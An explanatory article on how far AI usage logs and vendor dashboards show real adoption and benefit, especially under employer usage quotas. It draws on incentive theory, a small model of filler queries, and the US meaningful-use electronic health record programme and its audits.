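# How reliable is AI usage telemetry as evidence of adoption and benefit?

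## What usage logs record and what they are taken to show

Usage telemetry, also called usage logs, is the record that software automatically makes of who used it, when, how much and sometimes for what. Employers, software companies, researchers and governments rely on these records to estimate how far people have adopted artificial intelligence at work and how much it benefits them. Logs are cheap and continuous, and they cover everyone with an account, which few surveys do. But they record only events, from which people must infer adoption and benefit. Those inferences are less reliable under a usage mandate, because people then have a reason to produce events whether or not the events help them. A usage mandate is an employer's or government's requirement to use a tool, backed by a target, reward or penalty.

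A company can learn little about how much its staff use AI from an 80% active-user rate for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Microsoft counts a person as an active user after one intentional action in the previous 28 days, and it calculates the rate as a share of the people who hold a Copilot licence, who may be a small part of the staff. The rate would be 80% at a firm of 1,000 that bought 100 licences and saw 80 people send one prompt each that month, and also at a firm of 1,000 where everyone has a licence and 800 people work with the assistant all day. A firm can also raise its rate without any change in use by taking licences away from people who don't use them.

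### What the software records, and who holds it

The most basic record is the login. Most AI products also count queries, and many count tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) that companies use to measure and bill for a model's input and output. Programming tools record more. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, logs each programmer's prompts, the suggestions generated and accepted, the lines of code added and the credits spent. Anthropic gives customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, a daily count of users and sessions, the number of lines users accepted and a leaderboard of the ten largest contributors. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a file employers can download that lists each person's message count, first and last active days in the period, and rank among colleagues by messages sent.

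The vendor collects the usage logs, and the employer mostly sees summaries. OpenAI's analytics pages omit the text of messages, although its software sorts conversations into broad task categories. To get the underlying logs, an employer has to use OpenAI's separate compliance platform for enterprise customers. The AI developer, which may be the vendor or another company, has to process the full text of a message to answer it. Outside researchers usually have none of these records and rely on what the holders choose to publish or share.

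Two records of the same activity can give different totals. OpenAI warns that counts from its compliance data may differ from those in its analytics, partly because the raw data can include internal system messages. Microsoft likewise does not guarantee that totals built from its security and compliance records will match its usage reports. Records can also be incomplete. From 6 September to 3 November 2025, an error made Microsoft's dashboard understate meeting summaries and the hours of help it credits to Copilot. The later fix did not restore those weeks because some of the data no longer exists. GitHub notes that network settings can stop it from receiving data on a programmer's activity, and that its usage metrics leave out chat on its website and in its phone app. Someone with no recorded activity may therefore still have used the tool.

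### From a logged event to a benefit

Someone asks an assistant to draft a letter to a customer, and the company later reports that AI has made its staff more productive. Getting from the letter to the report takes a chain of five claims:

1. The software logged an event.
2. A person intended it.
3. It served that person's job.
4. Somebody used the output.
5. The result was better or cheaper than it would have been without the assistant.

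A usage log directly shows only that an event occurred. It can provide decent clues about the person's intention and whether they used the output, but very little evidence of whether the event served the job unless somebody reads the text. It can't show how the result compares with what the person would have written alone, because no log records that alternative.

Vendors have worked to distinguish intentional use. In Word, for example, opening the Copilot chat pane does not make someone an active user until they submit a prompt. But the definition of an active user changes. Since 11 December 2025, Microsoft has also counted people who view certain documents in Loop, its app for shared notes, if an AI note-taker generated the document during a meeting. A company's active-user count could therefore rise that month even if no more people asked the assistant for anything.

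Some organisations set GitHub Copilot to review every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) automatically. GitHub reports people who asked for a review separately from people who only received one, but treats them alike when it sorts users into cohorts by depth of adoption. Under its published rules, a programmer who receives automatic reviews on two days out of 28 seems to qualify for the "agent first" cohort. A programmer who asks Copilot Chat questions every day but applies no edits from it stays in the bottom cohort, labelled "passive users".

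People can send a prompt deliberately without meaning to get work done. Work use means interactions that people make because they help with the job. Quota-filling use means interactions that people make mainly to raise the count, such as repeated or pointless queries. The two look identical in a count of messages or tokens. The full text of the interactions helps identify obvious quota-filling, but it helps much less when someone asks a sensible question on a work topic without wanting the answer.

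Logs from programming tools come closest to showing that somebody used the output, though some of their counts are imprecise. GitHub records an acceptance when a programmer clicks its Copy button, but not when they press Ctrl+C. Anthropic's total of accepted lines does not fall when the programmer later deletes them. A stricter Anthropic measure counts the lines in each merged pull request that match what Claude Code wrote between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It excludes code that a programmer has substantially rewritten, defined as more than a 20% difference. Anthropic calls these figures a deliberate underestimate, and they show that the output survived into the shared code. Office software has had no measure as good. Microsoft explained in its 2025 documentation that its count of actions per feature covered only the initial prompt, and not whether the person then put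 the drafted text into an email.

To claim that the result was better or cheaper, vendors combine usage counts with figures from other sources. Microsoft's dashboard reports "Copilot assisted hours" by crediting six minutes to each search, summary or piece of drafting. The six minutes come from two studies, one in which 163 office workers found information that much faster with Copilot and another in which 147 drafted a blog post that much faster. The dashboard then multiplies the hours by a default rate of $72, so each such action adds $7.20 of "assisted value". The published formula gives the same value to a miscellaneous chat prompt, for which Microsoft's example is "How do you feel today, Copilot?" Opening the AI recap of a one-hour meeting adds a full assisted hour. Microsoft fairly describes these figures as broad approximations, but they are still calculated from counts of events,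 so if people send more prompts to meet a target, the estimated benefit rises with the count.

GitHub divides the average number of pull requests merged per engaged user by the average per passive user, so if the averages are 20 and 10 a month, the dashboard displays a multiplier of two. GitHub presents this figure as the potential lift from becoming more engaged, but people who write more code have more occasions to use a coding assistant, so the ratio would exceed one even if the assistant didn't help them. Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* describes an estimated annual value that customers can recalculate by changing the assumptions. OpenAI, the most careful on this point, offers surveys in which users report time saved, but cautions that the answers are not a causal measure of return.

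### Ten people, three adoption rates

Vendors know that one action in 28 days is a low threshold, and several have added stricter measures. Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments* sorts licence holders into five tiers based on the past 12 weeks. Habitual users have some use in at least nine of those weeks. Power users meet that test and also average 15 or more actions a week. Below them, novices average at least one action a week, low users have at least one action in the period, and non-users have none. The tiers first appeared in Microsoft's material for analysts, and Microsoft (2026) added a power-user view to the dashboard in August.

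The choice among these definitions matters more than one might expect. Here is an invented team of ten, all with licences.

| Person | Weeks with any use, of 12 | Actions in 12 weeks | Any action in last 28 days | Microsoft tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | 300 | yes | power |
| Bo | 12 | 120 | yes | habitual |
| Cara | 10 | 60 | yes | habitual |
| Dan | 9 | 9 | yes | habitual |
| Eve | 4 | 240 | yes | novice |
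| Finn | 6 | 30 | yes | novice |
| Gia | 3 | 12 | yes | novice |
| Hal | 1 | 1 | yes | low |
| Ivy | 2 | 5 | no | low |
| Jon | 0 | 0 | no | non-user |

Eight of the ten are active users under the 28-day rule, so adoption is 80%. It is 40% if adoption means at least habitual use, and 10% if it means power use. A press release could accurately report any of these figures.

Dan sent nine prompts in three months, one a week, and counts as habitual. Eve sent 240, more than Bo, Cara and Dan together, but counts as a novice because all her activity fell in the last four weeks. She is a power user on the four-week version of the tiers, which Microsoft publishes for companies that have only recently introduced Copilot.

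Microsoft bases the nine-week rule on research that puts the average time to form a habit at 66 days, and allows three weeks' slack for holidays. It also says that consistent users in its own data were less likely to stop. That may well be right, but it is evidence that use predicts further use, not that the habit benefits the user.

Definitions of active and heavy use also vary. Microsoft's adoption report for analysts has a setting that defines an active user as someone with one active day in the whole period, one in every four weeks, or one in every week. Microsoft's *AI adoption category in Adoption Score* sets a target of 12 active days in 28 and averages everyone's progress towards it, so a score of 50 could mean that every licence holder used Copilot on six days, or that half used it on 12 and the rest never opened it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise workspace analytics guide* (2026)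 defines power users as those in the top 20% by messages who are also active in at least three tools. Because that threshold is relative to colleagues, the share of power users can never pass about a fifth, however much use grows. Companies therefore learn almost nothing by comparing their "power users" across vendors.

In *Adoption Telemetry*, the consultant Young (2026) complains that a typical dashboard counts both someone who samples an assistant twice a week and someone whose whole job it has reshaped simply as active users. GitHub gives a similar reason for its cohorts. Young proposes a five-stage scheme with its own thresholds, but acknowledges testing it only on synthetic populations. So far, adding tiers has mostly separated users by level of activity in more detail.

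### Hospitals as the precedent

Medicine has had this problem for much longer. Clinicians use electronic health record (EHR) software to record care, place orders and read patients' histories. From 2011, a US programme known as meaningful use paid doctors and hospitals according to set measures of EHR use, and later penalised those that fell short. Clinicians met the software's requirements partly through workarounds, which are informal departures from the prescribed way of using a system in order to get the work done. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) explains that every certified EHR must maintain an audit log, a time-stamped record of who opened or changed which patient record. Required use, automatic logging and roughly two decades of checking by independent researchers make EHRs the best-studied precedent for AI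 usage targets.

To estimate hours of work from a log of clicks, researchers have to decide, for instance, whether a doctor was reading a note during a three-minute gap or had left the room. Rule and colleagues reviewed 102 studies based on such logs and found that only eight reported any validation of their measures. The 22 studies that defined after-hours work by the clock used seven different sets of hours. AI dashboards show similar variation in how they define their measures.

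The comparison with EHRs is limited because hospital doctors must record their work in the EHR and cannot treat patients for long without it, whereas most office staff can ignore an AI assistant and still do their jobs. A blank log is therefore ordinary for an AI assistant, though it would be alarming for an EHR. Padding is also more harmful in an EHR, where a false or pointless entry sits in a patient's file and colleagues may act on it. A pointless chatbot query wastes little more than tokens. Hospital evidence should still be a good guide to how people satisfy a measure while working around the system behind it, but it probably understates how much empty use an AI target can produce.

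## Theory: why counting use changes what the count means

When people are free to ignore an AI assistant, their use of it is some evidence of benefit. Let b be the benefit someone expects from a query and e the effort of sending it and checking the reply. If nobody is making them ask, a query implies that b is at least as large as e. One query is weak evidence, since asking a chatbot takes seconds and people are curious. Weekly use for a year is stronger evidence, because the person has repeatedly judged the effort worthwhile, knowing how earlier answers turned out. Stopping after two tries is some evidence that the person expects b to be less than e.

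Software companies can use activity counts to predict which customers will stay. Slack, which makes a workplace messaging program, judged that a team had "really tried" the product once it had exchanged 2,000 messages. Young cites Slack's founder as saying that 93% of such teams were still active. The threshold could predict who would stay because teams were sending messages to talk to each other. If Slack had paid a bonus at 2,000 messages, more teams would have reached the threshold and a smaller share of them would probably have stayed.

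Voluntary use is still an imperfect guide to benefit. It reflects the benefit users expect, which may differ from what they get and may not help their employer, as when someone uses the tool to plan a holiday. Voluntary use can also understate what a tool could do. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why workers hold back: they prefer established routines, don't want to spend time learning, or fear they will lose their jobs if they demonstrate what AI can do.

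A usage mandate adds a third quantity, p, the value to the employee of moving one query closer to the target. The employee now sends a query whenever b + p is at least e, so an observer can infer only that b was at least e − p. If a query takes one minute and the progress towards the target is worth two minutes to the employee, they will send it even if the answer is worthless to them. The mandate also hides people who tried the tool and found it useless, because they now appear in the log alongside everyone else.

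### Rewards attached to a measure

Central bankers ran into a version of this problem in the early 1970s. To control inflation, each bank tended to target the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these measures' relationships with income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account of the remark, describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

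Goodhart also made a point that the slogan omits, which is that authorities that have set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. An executive who has promised the board 90% adoption of an AI tool has the same incentive, and so has little reason to read employees' queries.

In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, police officers under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes can make the statistic less accurate by not recording complaints they are unlikely to solve. They can also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence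 for confessing to other people's burglaries. Similarly, when employees pad their AI use to meet a quota, they make the log less accurate and use up part of the working day.

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general mistake in 1975 as the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when the mistake is serious enough that an employer should not reward A at all. They wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when employers can measure some of the output well.

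In a two-task version of their argument, an employee divides attention between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which it can't. The employee's cost depends only on total attention, t₁ + t₂. If pay rises by α for each unit of t₁ and doesn't depend on t₂, moving a unit of attention from task 2 to task 1 raises pay by α at no extra cost. With any positive α, the employee therefore gives task 2 no attention. When α is zero, the wage is fixed, and the employee gains nothing by neglecting either task and may as well divide attention as the employer asks. If task 2 matters enough, the fixed wage is the better contract. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure.

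Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. They note that a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. They also suggest that their result may explain why a magazine might pay freelancers by the word but staff reporters a salary. AI use at work resembles the teaching example because queries are easy to count, while the quality of a legal opinion or a sales visit is hard to measure. The model also covers measures that respond to activities the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating the accounts. Entering filler queries is one such activity.

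Real quotas distort less than the two-task version suggests, because a quota stops rewarding queries once the employee reaches the target, and most people have other reasons to do their jobs properly. The loss is roughly the time employees spend on filler queries.

Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that when a performance measure differs from the employer's actual objective, pay based on that measure will generally give imperfect incentives, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. The best contract depends on how closely the measure and the objective are related. The effect of a usage target depends on whether the additional use it prompts increases the firm's output. Even if a firm's heaviest AI users were its best performers before it set a target, that correlation is no guide to what the target will achieve, because filler queries raise the count without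 adding to output.

### A small model of a usage quota

Suppose every query is either work use, w, or quota-filling use, g. The log shows only the total:

q = w + g

The employer sets a monthly target T. Missing it brings a penalty that the employee dislikes as much as losing F minutes, and each filler query takes c minutes. Someone whose work use already reaches T sends no filler. Someone below it needs T − w extra queries, and will send them if

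c(T − w) < F.

Suppose an employee, Mia, makes 60 work queries a month. Each filler query takes her one minute (c = 1), and the penalty for missing her target is equivalent to losing 200 minutes (F = 200). If the target is 200 queries, she needs 140 filler queries. These take 140 minutes, which is less than the penalty, so she sends them and logs 200. If the employer lowers the target to 100, she sends 40 filler queries and logs 100. Her logged use halves while her work use stays at 60, and she spends 100 fewer minutes on filler.

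Here is Mia with four invented colleagues who face the same penalty and the same cost of filler.

| Employee | Work queries | Logged, target 200 | Of which filler | Logged, target 100 | Of which filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leo | 20 | 200 | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Mia | 60 | 200 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Ned | 120 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| Ola | 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
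| Total | 450 | 850 | 400 | 670 | 220 |

Under the higher target, three of the five log exactly 200 queries and nobody logs between 1 and 199. This is bunching, an excess of counts at or just above a target with a gap just below it. When the target falls, the cluster moves to 100. Work alone would be unlikely to put so many people on the same round number, or to move them all to another one when the rule changes, so bunching is good evidence that people are responding to the target. It doesn't show how much of each person's count is filler. Leo and Ned both log 200, but 90% of Leo's queries are filler, compared with 40% of Ned's.

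Filler should also pile up before the deadline. Halfway through the month, Mia doesn't know whether her work will produce 50 queries or 90 by the end. If she sends 150 filler queries now and her work produces 90, 40 of the filler queries will have been unnecessary. If she waits until the last few days, she can send only as many as she needs. But a late rush is weaker evidence of filler than bunching is, because real month-end deadlines can also increase queries from sales teams and accountants.

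The third prediction is that when the employer lowers the target, total logged use falls by 180 queries, or 21%, while work use stays at 450. A manager who trusts the dashboard would think adoption was falling, although staff get as much work out of the tool as before. If the higher target had been sustaining useful work, work use would have fallen too, so lowering a target tests whether it was doing so. Gong and colleagues studied such a change at a Chinese medical-device company that had required 200 queries a month.

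Kay's row shows that cutting a target can increase filler among people who had given up on meeting it. Meeting the higher target would have taken her 200 minutes, no less than the penalty, so she accepted the penalty and her blank log was accurate. The lower target, however, is worth faking. Total filler falls only if enough of the others were padding their logs. Harsher penalties can also increase filler. With F at 250, Kay would meet even the target of 200, and the team's logged use would rise to 1,050 with no additional work use.

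Ola's count is the easiest to interpret. She had no reason to go beyond 200, so her last 50 queries are as informative as voluntary use. That wouldn't be true if the company ranked its staff by number of queries, because every extra query could then help her rank.

### When a quota teaches people something

The model has so far held w fixed, which leaves out the best argument for a mandate. Gong and colleagues note that a requirement may push workers past the initial effort of learning. Someone who has never used an assistant can't know what it would do for them, and finding out takes effort before any benefit is certain. Many people will put that off indefinitely, including some who would gain a great deal.

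Suppose Mia could spend K = 100 minutes learning to use the assistant properly, after which her work queries would rise from 60 to 130 a month. She is sceptical and expects the additional 70 queries to be worth only the effort they take. Without a target she won't bother to learn. Under a target of 200 she has to send 70 queries in their place anyway, and as filler they bring her nothing. Learning therefore saves her 70 minutes a month and repays its cost in the second month. In general she will learn if

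m[v(w₁ − w₀) + cr] > K,

where m is the number of months she expects the target to last, v the net gain she expects from each additional work query, w₀ and w₁ her monthly work queries before and after learning, and r the number of filler queries that work queries would replace. In Mia's case v is zero and the term cr does all the persuading.

A high target has an advantage here, because under a target of 100, learning would replace only 40 filler queries a month and Mia would need until the third month to recover her effort. An employer who lowers the target early because the log is full of filler might interrupt learning that was about to become worthwhile. If Mia discovers that the assistant is better than she expected, v rises and she keeps using it without any target.

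The strength of this argument depends heavily on c. If Mia can paste the same question repeatedly, taking six seconds each time, c is 0.1 and learning saves her only 7 minutes a month, so she needs 15 months to make up the time spent learning. A mandate encourages learning most when real use takes little more effort than fake use, but faking chatbot use takes very little effort. Mia also learns nothing from pasting the same question, so a month with 200 logged queries may include almost no practice.

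An employer can check whether people have learned by removing the target and waiting. Mia's logged use falls from 200 to 130 if she has learned, but to 60 if she has only been padding. The remaining use is voluntary, so it is again evidence that she finds the tool worth using. This favours a modest, temporary requirement over a large, permanent one, since people probably learn most of what they need to know about whether the tool suits their work from their first few real attempts.

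### What earlier studies of software use found

Information systems researchers were comparing voluntary and required use of software well before chatbots. In a 2000 paper, Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis followed 156 employees at four organisations, two where using a new system was voluntary and two where it was compulsory. Pressure from people whose opinions mattered to employees had a direct effect on their intention to use the system only where use was compulsory, and this effect weakened as they gained experience. Susan Brown and colleagues studied bank staff in 2002 and found that the usual links between people's views of a system and their intention to use it changed when use was mandatory. Both results fit the inference argument that use depends less on what people think of a tool when they have to use it.

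Even when use is voluntary, researchers have had trouble connecting it with performance. In *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, Burton-Jones and Straub (2006) found 14 broad measures of use in 48 articles from 1977 to 2005. Researchers had mostly chosen these measures because earlier studies had used them. Some earlier research linked more use to better individual performance, some linked it to worse performance, and some found no difference. Burton-Jones and Straub argued that use involves a person, a system and a task, and that a "lean" measure such as hours or frequency leaves out most of that activity. A richer measure could include how much someone used the features that matter for the task. By their standard, the active-user rates and query counts on AI dashboards are lean measures.

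Burton-Jones and Straub tested the idea on students in an intermediate accounting course at a university in the southern United States. In a 90-minute exam, each student built an Excel spreadsheet to decide how best to finance the purchase of an asset, and independent coders graded the results. Afterwards the students reported how many minutes they had spent, how absorbed they had been, and how much they had used Excel's features to compare data, test assumptions and draw conclusions. From the 171 usable responses, Burton-Jones and Straub concluded that a poor choice of measure could lead researchers to the opposite conclusion about whether use goes with good performance. Time is an ambiguous measure because a student who takes the full 90 minutes may be either thorough or struggling.

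The students' reports of their own behaviour could have produced this result, so Burton-Jones and Straub also recorded the screens of 46 students and had two coders rate their behaviour. The recordings supported the same conclusion more strongly. The exam was a short exercise with an obvious right tool, and the students had already completed eight similar cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. But the problem with counting minutes surely applies there too, since an office worker can also spend a long time on a tool for good or bad reasons.

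Richer measures would also be harder to fake, which means a higher c in the quota model, but people would still pad their counts if the target were close enough to their true use. Suppose the employer counted only queries that led to a saved document, and each convincing fake took three minutes. Mia's 140 filler queries would then take her 420 minutes, so she would accept the penalty of 200 and log her true 60. Under a target of 100, however, her 40 fakes would take only 120 minutes, and she would still send them.

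Some researchers wanted to drop use from the analysis. Grgecic et al. (2010), in *Rethinking the Concept of IT Use*, recount Peter Seddon's 1997 argument that use comes before benefits but doesn't cause them. They reply, reasonably, that nobody can benefit from a system without using it, and that the problem is poor measurement.

The most encouraging evidence for usage logs comes from hospitals. In *Performance Impacts of Information Technology*, Devaraj and Kohli (2003) asked whether earlier studies had struggled to find a return on computer spending because they measured the spending but not how much people used the technology. They followed eight hospitals in one private American health system for 36 months. Managers and clinicians there used decision support software to compare treatment plans, costs and insurers' contracts. A computer log supplied three measures of use: the number of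 reports people ran, the processing time, and the number of records behind each report.

More use went with lower mortality and higher revenue. Kohli estimated that a hospital could raise revenue by more than $140 per patient if its managers ran and used ten more reports a month, according to a press release from INFORMS, the society that published the study (*Judging Performance Impact of IT*, 2003). According to Xu's seminar notes on the paper, the analysis used fixed effects, meaning it compared each hospital with itself over time, so lasting differences between the hospitals couldn't produce the result. Devaraj and Kohli also controlled for patient demographics and staff numbers, and tested for reverse causation by checking whether use in earlier months helped predict later performance. These precautions are sensible, but eight hospitals under one owner are a small sample, and an energetic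 new manager could both increase the number of reports and improve care. Broader research also supports a link between use and performance. *Information Technology Impacts on Firm Performance* (Jeyaraj and Sabherwal, 2015) found a stronger relationship between technology spending and business value when studies took adoption and use into account.

A link like this should hold when people run a report because they have a question and then act on the answer. Kohli said that staff had to turn the analysis into action on the hospital floor. The link is also more credible because the study measured outcomes by death rates and revenue, which nobody can improve just by running more reports. The $140 is therefore an estimate for reports that managers run and use. If a hospital required every manager to run ten more reports a month, the log would soon record the increase, but the hospital would have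 little reason to expect the extra money.

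## Administrative records: the US meaningful-use programme and its audits

From 2011 the US government's meaningful-use programme paid doctors for completing tasks that could include generating at least one report listing their patients with a particular condition. The report could help a doctor find diabetics who were overdue for a check-up, but a doctor who printed it and never read it also met the requirement. Much of the programme worked this way, so its records are a very large example of software-use counts collected when payment depended on them.

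### How the programme paid for use

Congress created the programme in the HITECH Act, part of the economic stimulus law of February 2009. The money came through the public insurers Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), an audit by the US health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General, sets out Medicare's terms for doctors, dentists, podiatrists, optometrists and chiropractors. A professional who qualified from the first year could receive $18,000 for 2011 and $43,720 over five years. From 2015 Medicare reduced the fees it paid to those who failed to qualify.

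The programme had three increasingly demanding stages. *"Meaningful use" of electronic health records* reports that Stage 1 required professionals to meet 15 core measures and hospitals to meet 14. Both also had to meet five measures from a menu of ten. Some measures had to be met for a set percentage of patients or visits, while others required a single action or keeping a feature switched on.

| Stage 1 measure | Threshold | The least that would count |
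|---|---|---|
| Electronic order entry | More than 30% of patients on medication | One medication order per patient |
| Problem list | More than 80% of patients | One entry, or a note that the patient has no known problems |
| Drug interaction checks | The whole reporting period | Leaving the feature on |
| Exchange of clinical information | Once | One test of the software's ability to send it |
| Patient list (menu) | Once | One report |

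Professionals could claim an exclusion from some measures that didn't suit their practice. For example, someone who wrote fewer than 100 medication orders in the period could skip the order entry measure.

To claim the money, a professional typed the required figures into a government website and attested that they were true. The figures could cover any 90 consecutive days in the first year, but had to cover the full calendar year after that. The website checked for duplicate payments and dead claimants, among other things, but professionals kept the supporting documents themselves for six years in case of an audit.

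Medicaid also paid providers for a first year in which they only adopted, installed or upgraded the software. By the end of 2012, 24% of US hospitals had qualified for payment by this route alone, according to *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs* (2013). *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records* followed primary care providers who had taken such a payment and found that 41.9% later attested to meaningful use. Some of the others may have used the software without attesting, but the number of providers paid for adopting it is a poor guide to the number using it.

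### One order per patient

The Stage 1 order-entry measure is the percentage of patients with a drug on their medication list who have at least one medication order that somebody entered electronically. A doctor who sees 800 such patients in the reporting period needs 241 of them to exceed the 30% threshold. If each patient needs four prescriptions, the doctor can pass by entering one order for each of 241 patients, which is under 8% of the 3,200 orders, and writing the rest by hand. A doctor who enters all four orders for 241 patients gets the same score for four times as much use.

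The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, later counted orders instead. A CMS presentation on the 2015 to 2017 rules gives a threshold of more than 60% of medication orders, or 1,921 in this example, though providers still at Stage 1 in 2015 could use the old measure. The new version is a much better measure of how much ordering went through the software. It doesn't show who decided what to order, because any licensed professional authorised to enter orders could type them in. If a nurse copies a doctor's handwritten prescription into the system, the order counts, but the nurse sees any warning instead of the doctor.

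A large part of the case for electronic ordering is that the software can warn of a dangerous combination of drugs before the patient takes it. The programme covered these warnings with a separate measure, which a doctor met by leaving the feature on. Neither this measure nor the one for electronic ordering shows whether anyone read a warning or changed a prescription because of one.

### From 5% of patients to a single patient

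Some later measures depended on patients as well as clinicians. Stage 2, which began in 2014, required clinicians to offer more than half their patients timely online access to their records, usually through a secure website called a patient portal. More than 5% of patients then had to view their records, download them or send them to someone else. A doctor with 1,000 patients needed 51 of them to do so at least once.

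*Health Information Technology* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, analysed the figures providers submitted for 2015. Hospitals said they had offered online access to their records to 88% of patients on average, and 15% of the patients offered it had used it. For doctors and other professionals, the figures were 87% and 30%. To count as having offered access, a provider only had to give the patient the web address, login details and instructions, so a leaflet the patient never read could qualify. Healthcare Innovation reported that, in a national survey covering 2017, 28% of people had been offered access and had looked at their records, and about another quarter had been offered it but had not looked, so only about half remembered an offer. The survey included people who had seen no participating provider, which probably explains much of the gap.

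The count of views is harder to inflate because a patient has to log in. Some views were clearly useful. One woman told GAO that she had spotted a trend in her laboratory results and learned of a condition her doctor had failed to mention. Her login counted the same as that of someone who opened the portal once because a receptionist asked. In GAO's survey of providers, to which about a fifth responded, 58% of hospitals and 46% of professionals offered computers on site to encourage access. Fewer offered raffles or prizes to patients (6% and 10%) or incentives to clinical staff (7% and 14%). Prizes don't prove that the views were useless, since a raffle may introduce someone to a portal they go on to use, but a provider could reach 5% this way even if no patients learned anything.

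Many clinics would not have chosen to run a patient portal. Miller, Latulipe and colleagues (2016), in *Primary Care Providers’ Views of Patient Portals*, interviewed 20 staff at North Carolina health centres serving poorer patients and found that the main reason for having a portal was outside pressure, especially the federal requirement. Seven of the 20 worked at clinics that had already dropped one portal for lack of use and were planning another. That lack of use was fairly good evidence about what those patients wanted from the first portal, but a log produced under the mandate could easily have hidden it. The second portal might do better because, unlike the first, it did not require an email address, which few of the patients had.

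CMS relaxed the 5% rule after hospitals and doctors objected. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2015), the final rule it published that October, changed the requirements for 2015 to 2017. According to an American Hospital Association bulletin (2015), the threshold would fall from more than 5% of patients to at least one patient in 2015 and 2016, and was due to return to more than 5% in 2017. The doctor who had needed 51 patients now needed one. Asking one patient to log in before leaving the building was enough to meet the measure, so passing was almost no evidence of whether patients used their records.

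Hospitals continued to report the percentages. Murphy, Wang and Boland (2020) found that an average of 12.4% of discharged patients used their online records in 2016 across 2,362 hospitals (*Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*). Each hospital needed only one patient to do so to pass, so most of this use was unnecessary for passing and is better evidence that patients wanted the information. Hospitals still had some reason to promote their portals, because the 5% rule was due to return the next year. The percentages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points, which may explain why a 5% threshold caused so much trouble even though the average was more than twice that.

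### Scores far above the thresholds

*The Medicare Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2014) analysed attestations by 237,267 professionals up to 31 May 2013. On all 15 core measures, the most common score was between 90% and 100%, even where the threshold was as low as 30%. If clinicians had been doing just enough to be paid, their order-entry scores should have clustered a little above that 30% threshold. The finding is informative for only ten of the measures, because the other five were yes-or-no measures on which every pass is a full score. The data also covered only professionals who attested, and those who expected to fail had little reason to do so.

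Median results for hospitals were also well above the thresholds. In the 2013 study of early results, the median hospital that attested reported electronic medication orders for 92% of patients, compared with a threshold of 30%, and the middle half of hospitals reported between 74% and 99%. On the five measures with a 50% threshold, every median was above 95%.

Clinicians were probably using the software routinely. A hospital that moves its ordering off paper has good reason to move all of it, because running two systems is slow and dangerous. The quota model in the previous section predicted bunching because each filler query took the employee another minute. With an electronic record, most of the expense and effort comes at the start, when the hospital buys the software and retrains its staff. After that, each additional electronic order takes little effort and may even save time. A payment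 can therefore lead a hospital to switch without causing bunching at the threshold.

High scores could also come from default settings. If the software prints a summary after every visit, the doctor scores close to 100% for giving patients summaries, even if most patients throw them away. One click to record "no known problems" adds a patient to the problem-list count. AI tools can produce similar figures, for example when an assistant automatically reviews every change to a company's code. The absence of bunching is good evidence that clinicians weren't adding entries one at a time until they reached the target, but it doesn't show whether use was habitual or automatic. It also doesn't rule out made-up figures, since someone inventing a figure has no need to choose one just above the target.

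Later data suggest that use was routine, at least for ordering. By 2016 the measure counted orders rather than patients, which removed the easiest way to get a high score from little use, and Murphy and colleagues still found an average of 85.3% for medication orders. Hospitals also reported low figures where they depended on other people, with 12.4% for patients viewing their records and 38.7% for sending an electronic summary when they transferred or referred a patient elsewhere. They would presumably have reported higher figures if they had been inventing them wholesale. For summaries and problem lists, I don't expect the percentages alone to show whether use was routine.

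Professionals also chose which five menu measures to report and, in the first year, which 90 days to cover. The 2014 analysis found that 90.2% of professionals claimed at least one exclusion and half claimed two or more, and it described some of the patterns as troubling. Many exclusions were surely legitimate, since a chiropractor, for example, has little use for electronic prescribing. But an exclusion removes a measure on which the professional might have scored badly, so the remaining percentages make use look more complete than it was.

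### What the auditors found

The Inspector General's office randomly sampled 100 of the 250,470 professionals whom Medicare had paid a total of $6.09 billion between May 2011 and June 2014. It asked each for the documents supporting their attestations. Fourteen, who had received a total of $291,222, did not meet the requirements. From this sample, the office estimated that Medicare had made $729.4 million in improper payments, or 12% of the total.

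The 12% figure mostly reflects missing paperwork, which doesn't establish that the recipients failed to use the software. Twelve of the 14 professionals who were paid improperly could not produce paperwork, and they accounted for 87% of the improper payments in the sample. Six of them had no security risk assessment, which checks how well a practice protects its data, not how much anyone uses the record. Four couldn't show that they had generated the list of patients with a particular condition. Three lacked the patient-visit data behind their percentages, and one of the 12 had two of these faults. A thirteenth professional had reported on 90 days instead of a full year.

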